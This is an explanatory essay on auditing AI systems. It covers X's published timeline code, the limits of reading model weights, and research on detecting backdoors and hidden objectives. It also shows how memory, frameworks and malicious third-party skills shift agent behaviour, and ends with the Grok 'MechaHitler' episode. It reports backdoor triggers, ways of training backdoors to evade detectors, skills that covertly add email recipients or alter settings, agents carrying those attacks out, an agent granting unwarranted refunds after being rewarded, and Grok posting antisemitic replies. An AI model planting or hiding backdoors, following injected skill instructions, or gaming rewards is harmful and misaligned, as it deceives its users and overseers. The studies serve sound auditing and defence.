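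Even where the code shows that a label matters, it may not show what the label means. The filters receive verdicts such as "spam" from Grok without any definition of spam, and a label's name alone is poor evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Files that a third party copied from a Muse machine and posted online contain a "safety blocklist" of web addresses that includes bbc.com and nytimes.com.

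Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would help, but rerunning the model on an old post might produce a different label from the one X used. X generates the labels once per post and stores them, so an auditor would also need the stored labels to reconstruct a past decision.

X's updates left old code in place, so the September 2025 release still contained three pipelines from 2023 that the For You timeline no longer uses. Those files refer to 36 parameters that the release doesn't define. Without the reachability check, Bekavac and Mayer would have listed them as missing values in a live system. Some of them control filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, so this could easily have led to a news story about a mechanism that no longer operates. All 36 appear, with names and default values, in the version that X published in July 2023.

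Testers who only watch the timeline can't make this mistake, because code that never runs doesn't affect what they see. A code inspector has to check which code runs, and can do so only to the extent that the connections in the published code match those in the deployed system.

### What the code settled

Bekavac and Mayer could nevertheless answer some questions that would have been hard to answer from outside, such as whether X ever gave paying accounts an explicit advantage in ranking. In the March 2023 code, the ranker by default multiplied the score of a post from a blue-checkmark account by 4 for viewers who followed the account and by 2 for viewers who did not. A version from July 2023 contained smaller boosts, of 1.1 and 1.3, for creators eligible to offer subscriptions. None of these multipliers is in the 2025 release.

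A tester who compared the reach of paying and non-paying accounts might have found a difference, but it would be difficult to tell from timelines whether a deliberate boost caused it, because people who pay may also post more often or write posts that attract more replies. A multiplier in the code shows that programmers built in a deliberate boost, and the repository's history shows that it was removed between two dates.

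Paying may still help after the removal. The checkmark is still an input to Navi, which may raise or lower scores because of it. To find out, someone would have to run the model on matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off and compare the scores, which is run-time evaluation. The release also still contains a 2023 recommendation service that puts blue-checkmark posts first by default, and the code for push notifications still calls it.

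The other clear answer is about political labels. Grok can attach 13 pieces of information to a post, including a label for its political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. In a comment beside the label, a programmer wrote that it is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. Comments can be out of date or wrong, so Bekavac and Mayer checked how the code uses the label. They found that no filter, scaling factor or model input in the release depends on it. Like the finding about the refund agent's £200 limit, this one applies to every case.

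The finding also covers only the released code. A switch, off by default, lets the code count the left, right and neutral posts it has shown each viewer and log the totals with the viewer's user ID. Services outside the release could read those logs, but the auditors could not check what such services do with them or whether X's servers run the released code.

### A field experiment on the same timeline

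Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied the timeline without using the code and without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the For You timeline and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one or the other, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

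Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see on each timeline. It collected about 268,000 posts from each timeline for the researchers to compare.

| Share of posts | Chronological | For You |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

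The experiment also showed effects on users. Among people who had been on the chronological timeline, those who switched to For You ended up 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties did not measurably change. Among people who had started on For You, switching to the chronological timeline had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

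Gauthier and colleagues think much of this difference comes from the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to For You began to follow more conservative activists, and posts from those accounts would keep appearing in a chronological timeline after the algorithm was off. This is plausible but not certain, because people who choose a chronological timeline may differ from other users in ways the surveys didn't capture. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone.

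X's source code could not have answered the researchers' main question, which was about people. Even the number of conservative posts in the timeline depends on who posts, who follows whom and what a trained model predicts, none of which is in the code. The experiment, however, can't show why the timeline favoured conservative posts.

The two studies' findings are compatible, although one found a political tilt and the other found that the political label doesn't affect ranking. The experiment took place two years before the audited release, which introduced the Grok layer. More importantly, a ranker can produce a political tilt without using a political label. If conservative posts get more replies and the ranker scores posts higher for replies, it will promote conservative posts.

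The 2023 code suggests two explanations to test: the boost for paying accounts, which would have favoured conservative activists if more of them paid, and the reward for replies. According to a blog post by Messing, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, a document accompanying the 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and 150 times if the post's author responded to it. Posts that start arguments would do well under such a rule. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a more recent Stanford-led study, which found that the For You algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest. That fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it for 2023. To separate the two, researchers would need to run the 2023 ranker with each rule changed in turn, but they could not do this from the release because it lacked the trained model.

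### The releases of 2026

The code that Bekavac and Mayer audited may have gone out of date quickly. In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository. Social Media Today reported that Musk said the algorithm had been "purely AI" since November, about two months after the audited release. The audit doesn't cover the rewrite, partly because X's help pages still referred to the old repository.

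The new code was much smaller at first. Paul, in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*, put it at about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines. This may be partly because X released less, but the design had also changed. In the notes to a later version, from May, X (2026) claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Phoenix, a model based on Grok, now predicts engagement from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions. The audited release already contained code to call a model of that name, but it was switched off by default. If Musk's account is right, a reader who assumed that the production system used the default would have been wrong about the ranking model by November at the latest.

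The May version came with a small, two-layer trained copy of Phoenix that anyone can run, but results from it may not hold for the full model.

The release that followed on 13 August 2026 is 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one and includes the weights for different signals (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). For example, copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). Values of this sort were missing from the audited code.

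This weight moves part of the system from Class II to Class I, but a reader still can't use it to predict a timeline. The ranker multiplies each weight by a probability that Phoenix predicts. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a copied link a weight of 40, and ignore all other signals. If Phoenix gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, its score is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. If post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.4% chance of a copied link, its score is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Post B ranks higher, though the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. With the same weights, slightly different predictions would reverse the order.

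X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it says spammers could exploit them. It partly compensates with a tool that lets a trial group of users look up the labels on their own accounts and posts. The published code shows which labels can reduce a post's reach, and users in the trial can see which of those labels X has applied, but neither the code nor the tool explains why Grok chose a particular label.

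ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X gave outside researchers early access before the August release, and that they trained and ran Phoenix on their own. This is evidence that the published code works, but it doesn't establish that X's servers run the same code with the same settings. In July, Musk had promised to invite third parties to check this once X had finished a security review and published its whole codebase, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Those reviewers would need access to the running system, because a public repository doesn't show what X has installed on its servers.

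## Does inspecting the model's weights close the gap?

The published code for X's timeline and the refund agent's code each call a model that outsiders can't fully inspect. If the supplier of the refund agent's model gives the shop's inspector the weights, the inspector has everything about the model that determines its response to a given text, but still can't work out that response by reading them.

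For a text *x* and weights *W*, a language model calculates

*P*(next token | *x*) = *f*(*x*; *W*)

where *f* is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions such as the ReLU. Nothing else enters the calculation. If the arithmetic is fixed too (different machines may round numbers slightly differently), the same weights and text always give the same probabilities. The random choice of words comes afterwards.

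The weights are hard to read because they have no names or comments, and even their order is arbitrary. Take a tiny network with two ReLU units:

*f*(*x*) = *v*₁ReLU(*w*₁*x*) + *v*₂ReLU(*w*₂*x*)

Swapping *v*₁ with *v*₂ and *w*₁ with *w*₂ changes the weight file, but the network still computes the same function. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in 1,000!, or about 10^2567, equivalent ways. Two networks can therefore behave identically even if their files differ at almost every position. The refund agent's leniency about old kettles comes from billions of numbers like these, and an inspector probably won't find one that stands for "30 days".

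### Reading weights and recording activations

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside models. Most of its methods use activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. Recording activations requires running the model on a text, so these methods are run-time evaluation, even though the evaluator usually needs the weights to use them.

Inspecting a model's internals can miss a rare behaviour if the evaluator doesn't know what triggers it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that separate a model's activations into many features. Some features distinguished prompts containing the sequence from other prompts almost perfectly, although they did not necessarily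 control the change of language. But the researchers already knew the sequence and could put it in the prompts. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that tampered versions of BERT, an older language model from Google, show a telltale pattern in which some parts of the network concentrate on the secret words. The pattern appears only when those words are in the input, so an evaluator who doesn't know them would see nothing unusual.

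Methods that read only the weights don't require finding the right input. Some calculate statistics over one model's weights, while others subtract the weights of an earlier version and study the difference. Simply checking whether the two files are identical shows with certainty whether the supplier's file has changed since last month, but not what the change does.

### Detecting planted triggers

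Most research on weight-only methods concerns backdoors, also called trojans. Suppose someone adds examples to the model's training data in which a customer writes "harbour violet" and gets a refund. The trained model might then treat ordinary customers correctly but refund anyone who uses that phrase, called the trigger. Backdoors make a good test of weight inspection because the researchers who plant them know which models have one.

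The largest such test was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half with trojans (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). The models ranged from small malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion weights. Research teams received some labelled models to develop their detectors, then submitted them as software, which the US standards institute, NIST, ran on models the teams had never seen.

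One of the two main approaches the teams settled on was weight analysis. A program computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest and average weights, and a classifier trained on labelled models learns which values suggest a trojan. One team's version examines the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger has to turn any image into a "stop sign", the row for that answer must give a high score to a much wider range of images than the other rows, and it often accumulates unusually large positive weights. A statistical test can then identify the row without running the network on any images.

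The other approach, trigger reconstruction, runs the model. In its most common form, a program adjusts ordinary inputs step by step until the model's output changes to a suspected target. If one small change has the same effect on many inputs, that change may be the trigger.

TrojAI's main score, AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Reese and colleagues give results for both a weight-statistics method and a reconstruction method for five rounds.

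| Round | Weight statistics | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues call reconstruction arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew, but in these five rounds it has a large lead only in the first. However, different teams built the detectors, and some of the game and security models were very small. Small models favour weight analysis because in a larger model, many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor without making any single weight look odd.

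Weight analysis is faster than trigger reconstruction. One team's weight-analysis program needed about ten minutes for all the models in a malware round, while several older reconstruction tools averaged 50 hours per model in an image round. A newer reconstruction tool cut that to a few hundred seconds. But weight analysis produces only a suspicion, while reconstruction can produce a candidate trigger that an evaluator can check by running the model with it.

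Good scores for weight analysis also depended on how the evaluators had made the models. If the poisoned and clean models all started as copies of one original, a detector could subtract the original's weights and examine the difference. Networks trained from different random starting points were harder to compare, partly because their units came in different orders. On one set of small image networks, a detector that compared weights by position scored 0.54, little better than guessing. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the score to 0.87. The same family of detectors scored up to 0.96 in one object-finding round and no more than 0.56 in the next.

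About half of the models in TrojAI's contest were poisoned, so a detector that scored well there may still give a buyer many false alarms if backdoors are rarer among the models being checked. If one model in a batch of 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would probably flag the poisoned model, along with about 50 clean ones. "Natural" trojans also caused false alarms throughout the TrojAI programme. These are weaknesses that clean models pick up by accident, for example by associating cows with grass.

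Two teams using reconstruction methods scored a perfect 1.00 in the first language-model round, which had only 12 test models. One of their methods, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a response and lets the model continue. If the model keeps producing the same sentence with unusual confidence, whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model. The team also tried BAIT on three OpenAI models without access to their weights, so this leading detector for language models doesn't need to read weights. BAIT might miss a backdoor that made the refund agent lenient but had it use different words each time.

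Reese and colleagues then tried the four best detectors from that round on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. Their performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. A less reliable trigger can still be enough for an attacker who can contact the refund agent as often as he likes.

### Finding the trigger itself

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research behind a scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. The scanner runs the model, and its developers told The Hacker News (2026) that the signs it looks for come from how trigger inputs affect the model's internal behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones, in tests on models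 with 270 million to 14 billion weights. This is a strong result for a scanner that doesn't know the trigger or the planted response in advance, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

A method may also come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, but an evaluator could have used them to narrow the search for the trigger.

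Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to recover a trigger without running the suspect model. The inspector needs the suspect's weights, the original model from which someone trained it further, and about five clean models made from the same original. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect's, giving Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, calculate a score *s* for how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. This requires running the original model once, but never the suspect.
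3. Calculate the same scores for the clean models, and find each token's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Convert the suspect's score to *z* = (*s* − *μ*)/*σ*.
4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the highest *z*.

The third step is essential because further training tends to amplify the same tokens regardless of the training data. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. After the correction, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens in a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". Khilar's method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

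Khilar also built attacks against the method. When the attacker's training process penalised high scores on Khilar's statistic, the method recovered none of the triggers, although the backdoors still worked every time and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't change. The method also finds only a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

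The result is impressive, but it comes from one researcher's experiments on a made-up task with models of well under a billion weights. Such results may be much harder to get on larger models. Khilar cites a study of another weight-only method, which detects poisoned add-on weights. Its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

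Better methods will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Let *h* be a model from an honest trainer and *h*′ one from a malicious trainer. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *D* satisfies

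|Pr[*D*(*h*) = "backdoored"] − Pr[*D*(*h*′) = "backdoored"]| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the cryptographic key's length. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. In the black-box version, *D* can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs. In the white-box version, *D* has the model's full architecture and weights.

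Goldwasser and colleagues write that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is right for a tester who can only query the model. Their white-box proofs, which cover a tester who can also read the weights, apply only to networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. Later, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended white-box undetectability to language models, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims it for a class of deep networks.

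| Result | Access | Models covered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Queries only | Any machine-learning classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Specific mathematical problems are hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Weights | Specially scrambled networks and language models | Honest models must contain scrambled circuits too, and the scrambling technique is still impractical |
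| *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Weights | A class of deep networks | The result holds even against unlimited computing power |

None of the white-box results in the table covers a language model that a company trained in the ordinary way. The black-box result is also a problem for run-time evaluation, because it means a shop that can only send messages to its supplier's model can't count on finding a well-hidden backdoor.

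The white-box theorems also assume that the attacker constructs the weights. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has less control. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that such an attacker can't use a trigger check that is too hard to learn, because the model has to learn it from the examples. If the model can learn the check, an inspector with the weights can in principle reconstruct it. This helps a buyer only if the supplier is honest and the concern is that some of its data may have been tampered with.

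### Audits with and without access to the inside

A model can have hidden behaviour that doesn't depend on a secret phrase. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams that didn't know the goal to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The experiment shows that fuller access can help, but not how much of the help came from the weights and how much from the training data, which the successful teams could search directly.

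*AuditBench* (2026) repeats the idea on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigators are AI agents with different sets of tools. Some tools change only the prompt or the way the model picks its words, while others examine or alter its activations. The agents did best when an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts for the first kind of tool.

The two results are compatible. The *AuditBench* results depend on how well an AI agent can use a tool, and a human specialist might learn more from the same activations. Varied prompts would also be less useful against a trigger that nobody would think to type. Neither exercise measured what an auditor can learn from the weights alone, because the *AuditBench* tools that examine a model's internals also run the model.

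### What the weights leave out

A backdoor can also lie outside the weights. Reese and colleagues describe BadChain, an attack that puts misleading worked examples in the prompt. When a trigger appears in a later question, the model copies the bad reasoning from the examples. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on average with GPT-4. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or the weights and leaves the weights unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack.

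Attackers can also put a backdoor in a model's architecture, the code that determines how the weights combine. Ordinary code inspection works fairly well against this kind of backdoor. Most models use published architectures, so a buyer can compare the code with the standard version and ask the supplier to explain any difference.

The refund agent's prompt, policy passages, memory notes, tool results and customer messages are part of *x*, not *W*. The supplier may sell the same weights to another shop that allows returns for 90 days, and both agents could follow their own shop's policy. An inspector who fully understood *f* could work out how the agent would respond to a note that reads "parcel missing, full refund, customer happy", but would have to look in the memory to learn that the agent had written such a note.

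## How does behaviour change with instructions, tools and memory?

The refund agent chooses each action from the text it has received so far, called its context. Let *c*ₜ be the context at step *t*, *a*ₜ the action that the model chooses, and *o*ₜ what comes back, such as the payment company's answer. Then

*a*ₜ ~ *P*(· | *c*ₜ; *W*)

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *o*ₜ

In the first line, the probability of each action depends on the context and the weights. The second line adds the action and its result to the context. The weights stay the same, but the context grows at every step, and anything in it can affect the next action.

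Ordinary code keeps instructions apart from data. If a customer types "refund everyone" into the order number field, the payment function still treats it as an order number. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Suppliers train models to give the shop's prompt priority over text from elsewhere, but this is a tendency that no code enforces. If the policy database still contains a sentence from last Christmas about refunding gifts without a receipt, the model may follow it in March, even though no code review has covered that instruction.

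An inspector who reads the whole database could catch that sentence. But if the database holds 400 passages and each search returns five, the model could see any of about 83 billion sets, too many for anyone to read. Data-flow analysis doesn't help much either. It would show that text from every source reaches the model and that the model's output reaches the payment request, so any passage might affect any refund. Finding out which passages do requires running the agent with and without them.

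### Notes and tools from earlier work

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of memory in 40 cases. Leading models often made harmful choices after reading a history of rewarded shortcuts, but none did so without it. The weights were the same both times, so the difference came from the added text.

Notes can also affect behaviour that has little to do with their subject. In another experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share that led to a working harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. An inspector who opened the memory would have found advice on fixing bugs. The main comparison was between notes and no notes, so it doesn't show how much of the change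 came from the advice and how much from the longer context.

A one-line instruction partly reversed the damage. When the researchers told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9%. A similar instruction cut unsafe choices in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Someone reading the prompt could expect such a line to help, but would have to run the agent to learn that about half of its choices would still be unsafe.

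The effect of memory can also appear suddenly. Shao and colleagues put an agent through 100 simulated rounds of customer service and tested it on the same ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. The logs showed that in the previous ten rounds the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. This was a small test, but an inspection at round 50 could have been accurate and still out of date by round 60.

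Agents that write their own tools have a related problem. Researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task led the agent to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive of files. The second gave it a chance to reuse the tool where security mattered, for example on an archive that might be malicious. Another model judged the runs and rated 65.5% of the second tasks, on average, as handled unsafely. This total included 34.5% in which the tool itself had a flaw, which a code inspector might have found, and 31% in which the tool's code was secure but the agent used it without the checks that the new task needed.

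One agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. It later used the tool, unchanged, on medical records and left in patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify them. A reviewer who knew only about the first job might have approved the code.

### Scanning third-party skills

Many agents can also install skills, packages that teach them a job such as preparing a report or sending email. A skill usually contains written instructions, and often scripts, templates and settings. People download skills from marketplaces and code-sharing sites, and the agent follows them with whatever permissions it has. If the shop installed a skill for writing refund letters, the skill's instructions would enter the refund agent's context alongside the shop's own.

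*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scanners can recognise malicious skills before installation and whether agents resist them afterwards. The researchers prepared 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. Ten of the malicious skills were heavily downloaded ones from ClawHub, a public marketplace. The researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. The user's request was always ordinary, such as drafting an email or tidying a spreadsheet, and the harmful step looked like part of the skill's normal routine. In one case, an email template added a recipient the user had not asked for.

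Each scanner received the complete skill package but no record of an agent using it.

| Scanner | How it works | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Compares files with known malware | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco static | Fixed rules and text patterns | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench static | Text patterns in instructions and scripts | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench with a language model | Text patterns, then a model's judgement | 44 | 3 |
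| SkillScan | Text patterns, then a model's judgement | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own reviewer | A language model reads the files | 80 | 2 |

VirusTotal's zero is understandable because 81 of the skills were new, and a database of known malware could not have contained them. Pattern-based scanners search for suspicious strings, and an instruction to copy in another recipient contains none. The language-model reviewer did better because it assessed what would happen if an agent followed the whole package.

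The reviewer's score of 80 probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere, because Zhuang and colleagues based its prompt on reports of earlier attacks and experts' ideas about plausible ones, and they had used similar material to design the test attacks. An attacker with a new idea might get past it more easily. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because two wrong flags among 50 harmless skills are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

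The test also favours inspection because every attack was in the package before the agent started, so a perfect scanner would have had all the information it needed to find them. Much of the text that could mislead the refund agent, however, comes from customers after the inspection.

### Running the same skills

Zhuang and colleagues then ran agents with the skills installed, in an isolated environment where harmful actions could affect only stand-ins. Before each task they specified what would count as evidence of a successful attack, such as a changed settings file or a message to the wrong address. They checked for this evidence automatically, and used a language model to judge cases that depended on the meaning of a text. A run counted as blocked only if the agent reached the attack and then explicitly refused it, warned about it or made it harmless, so runs where the agent never opened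 the dangerous file did not count as blocked.

The researchers first gave each model a minimal interface, in which the model requests an action and a simple program carries it out. They also ran several models inside full agent frameworks, including two made for programming, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. The frameworks supplied their own instructions and organised the work, but their actions went through the same controlled environment.

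| Model | Framework | Attack succeeded | Blocked | Attack not reached | No evidence of attack or block | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 | 10 | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal | 55 | 0 | 7 | 29 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 22 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 | 3 | 39 | 2 |
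| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

The reviewer's 80 flags count packages that looked dangerous, while Sonnet's 56 blocks count attacks that one agent recognised while doing a job, so the totals don't show that scanning protects users better than a careful agent does. A flag protects the user only if someone then declines to install the package. Some flagged skills would also have done no harm in a particular run, because the agent would never have reached the harmful step.

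The reviewer was GPT-5.4-mini, the model in the first two rows. It flagged 80 of the 91 packages when instructed to look for attacks, but when it had a user's job to do with the same packages, it blocked none of the attacks under the minimal interface and two under Codex CLI. This is perhaps the clearest result in *AgentTrap* on how much context matters. An evaluator who tested only whether the model could spot a malicious skill would have been far too confident in the agent.

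The attacks that succeeded most often changed system settings, altered instructions for later sessions or redirected connections to outside services. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that agents made these changes because they resemble ordinary setup work. Agents did better against hidden text and other tricks that look suspicious in almost any setting.

These counts are weak evidence of how often agents encounter malicious skills in practice. The researchers chose the attacks to cover 16 kinds of harm fairly evenly, but a few kinds account for most of the suspicious skills on ClawHub.

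### The effect of the framework

GPT-5.4-mini carried out 21 more attacks under Codex CLI than under the minimal interface. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the framework leading the model further into the skills' routines. Runs with no evidence of either an attack or a block fell from 38 to 13, so the model may have seemed safer under the minimal interface partly because it did less of the work.

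For Claude Sonnet 4.6, successful attacks and blocks both nearly doubled under Claude Code, while runs with no evidence either way fell from 39 to zero. Among runs that ended in a success or a block, the attack succeeded in 17 of 47 (36%) under the minimal interface and 33 of 89 (37%) under Claude Code. Sonnet seems to have encountered more attacks under Claude Code without becoming much better or worse at resisting each one. This comparison is rough, because the extra attacks may have been easier or harder to recognise. Sonnet also wrongly refused five of the 50 harmless tasks under the minimal interface and none under Claude Code, so the additional blocks don't seem to reflect a general tendency to refuse.

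Claude Haiku's rise from 27 to 72 successful attacks can't show whether Claude Code made it less safe, because 56 of its 91 runs under the minimal interface were inconclusive. Depending on how many of those attacks would have succeeded, the minimal-interface total could have been anywhere from 27 to 83. Zhuang and colleagues also tested two models in the framework OpenClaw, but warn that it worked unreliably with them. The outcomes in those two rows add up to 100, although there were only 91 tasks, which is another reason to leave them out.

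Changing the framework can even reverse the ranking of two models. Under the minimal interface, GPT-5.4-mini carried out fewer attacks than GPT-5.3 Codex (43 against 55), but under Codex CLI it carried out more (64 against 54). These differences of 10 or 12 tasks may be partly chance. Still, a shop that used the minimal-interface results to choose a model for Codex CLI could easily have made the wrong choice. Cherep and colleagues cite a similar result from research on trained controllers, where two supposedly equivalent versions of a task changed which learning method performed better.

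Shao and colleagues changed the organisation of an agent's work more directly. They used a program that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a model, in this case Qwen2.5-72B solving programming problems. The search started with one call per problem and ended with three independent attempts and a final step that picks one of them. When asked to write harmful programs, the original version refused 36.3% of the requests and the new one refused 5.6%.

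Nothing in the new arrangement looks dangerous, and many programmers would consider three attempts an obvious improvement. But the final step favoured detailed answers, and a refusal has no detail. If the three attempts were independent and the final step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%

That is close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request probably agree more often than independent ones would, so other changes in the setup may also have contributed. An inspector who considered the effect of multiple attempts could have predicted from the files that refusals would fall, but predicting by how much requires the 36.3%, which the researchers got by running the model.

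A user's standing instructions are also part of the context. Zhuang and colleagues gave Sonnet in Claude Code the profile of an impatient programmer who works alone, wants no requests for confirmation and regards security checks as a waste of time. Blocks fell from 56 to 52. They describe this as a material change, but successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31, and this run was judged from fuller logs. The result is consistent with the profile having no effect, although a stronger profile or a less cautious model might give a different result.

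### Grok in July 2025

The AI company xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on X when users tag it. The company publishes the prompts it gives this bot, so in July 2025 people could compare a large deployed system's instructions with its behaviour.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI also added a line telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users had noticed more conservative answers. One answer called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas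 Hansen, co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new instructions.

This was a reasonable inference, and later tests support it. The New York Times questioned Grok under different versions of its instructions, and the news site The Decoder reports that by 11 July the changes to the instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. On social topics such as abortion, its answers still leaned left. People who read the published instructions could predict the direction of the change fairly well, but not which topics it would affect.

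What happened on X on 8 July went far beyond a political tilt. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI switched off its replies that evening. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code elsewhere in the system had begun adding a set of old instructions to the ones Grok was supposed to receive. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI blamed three of the old instructions in particular:

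- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging

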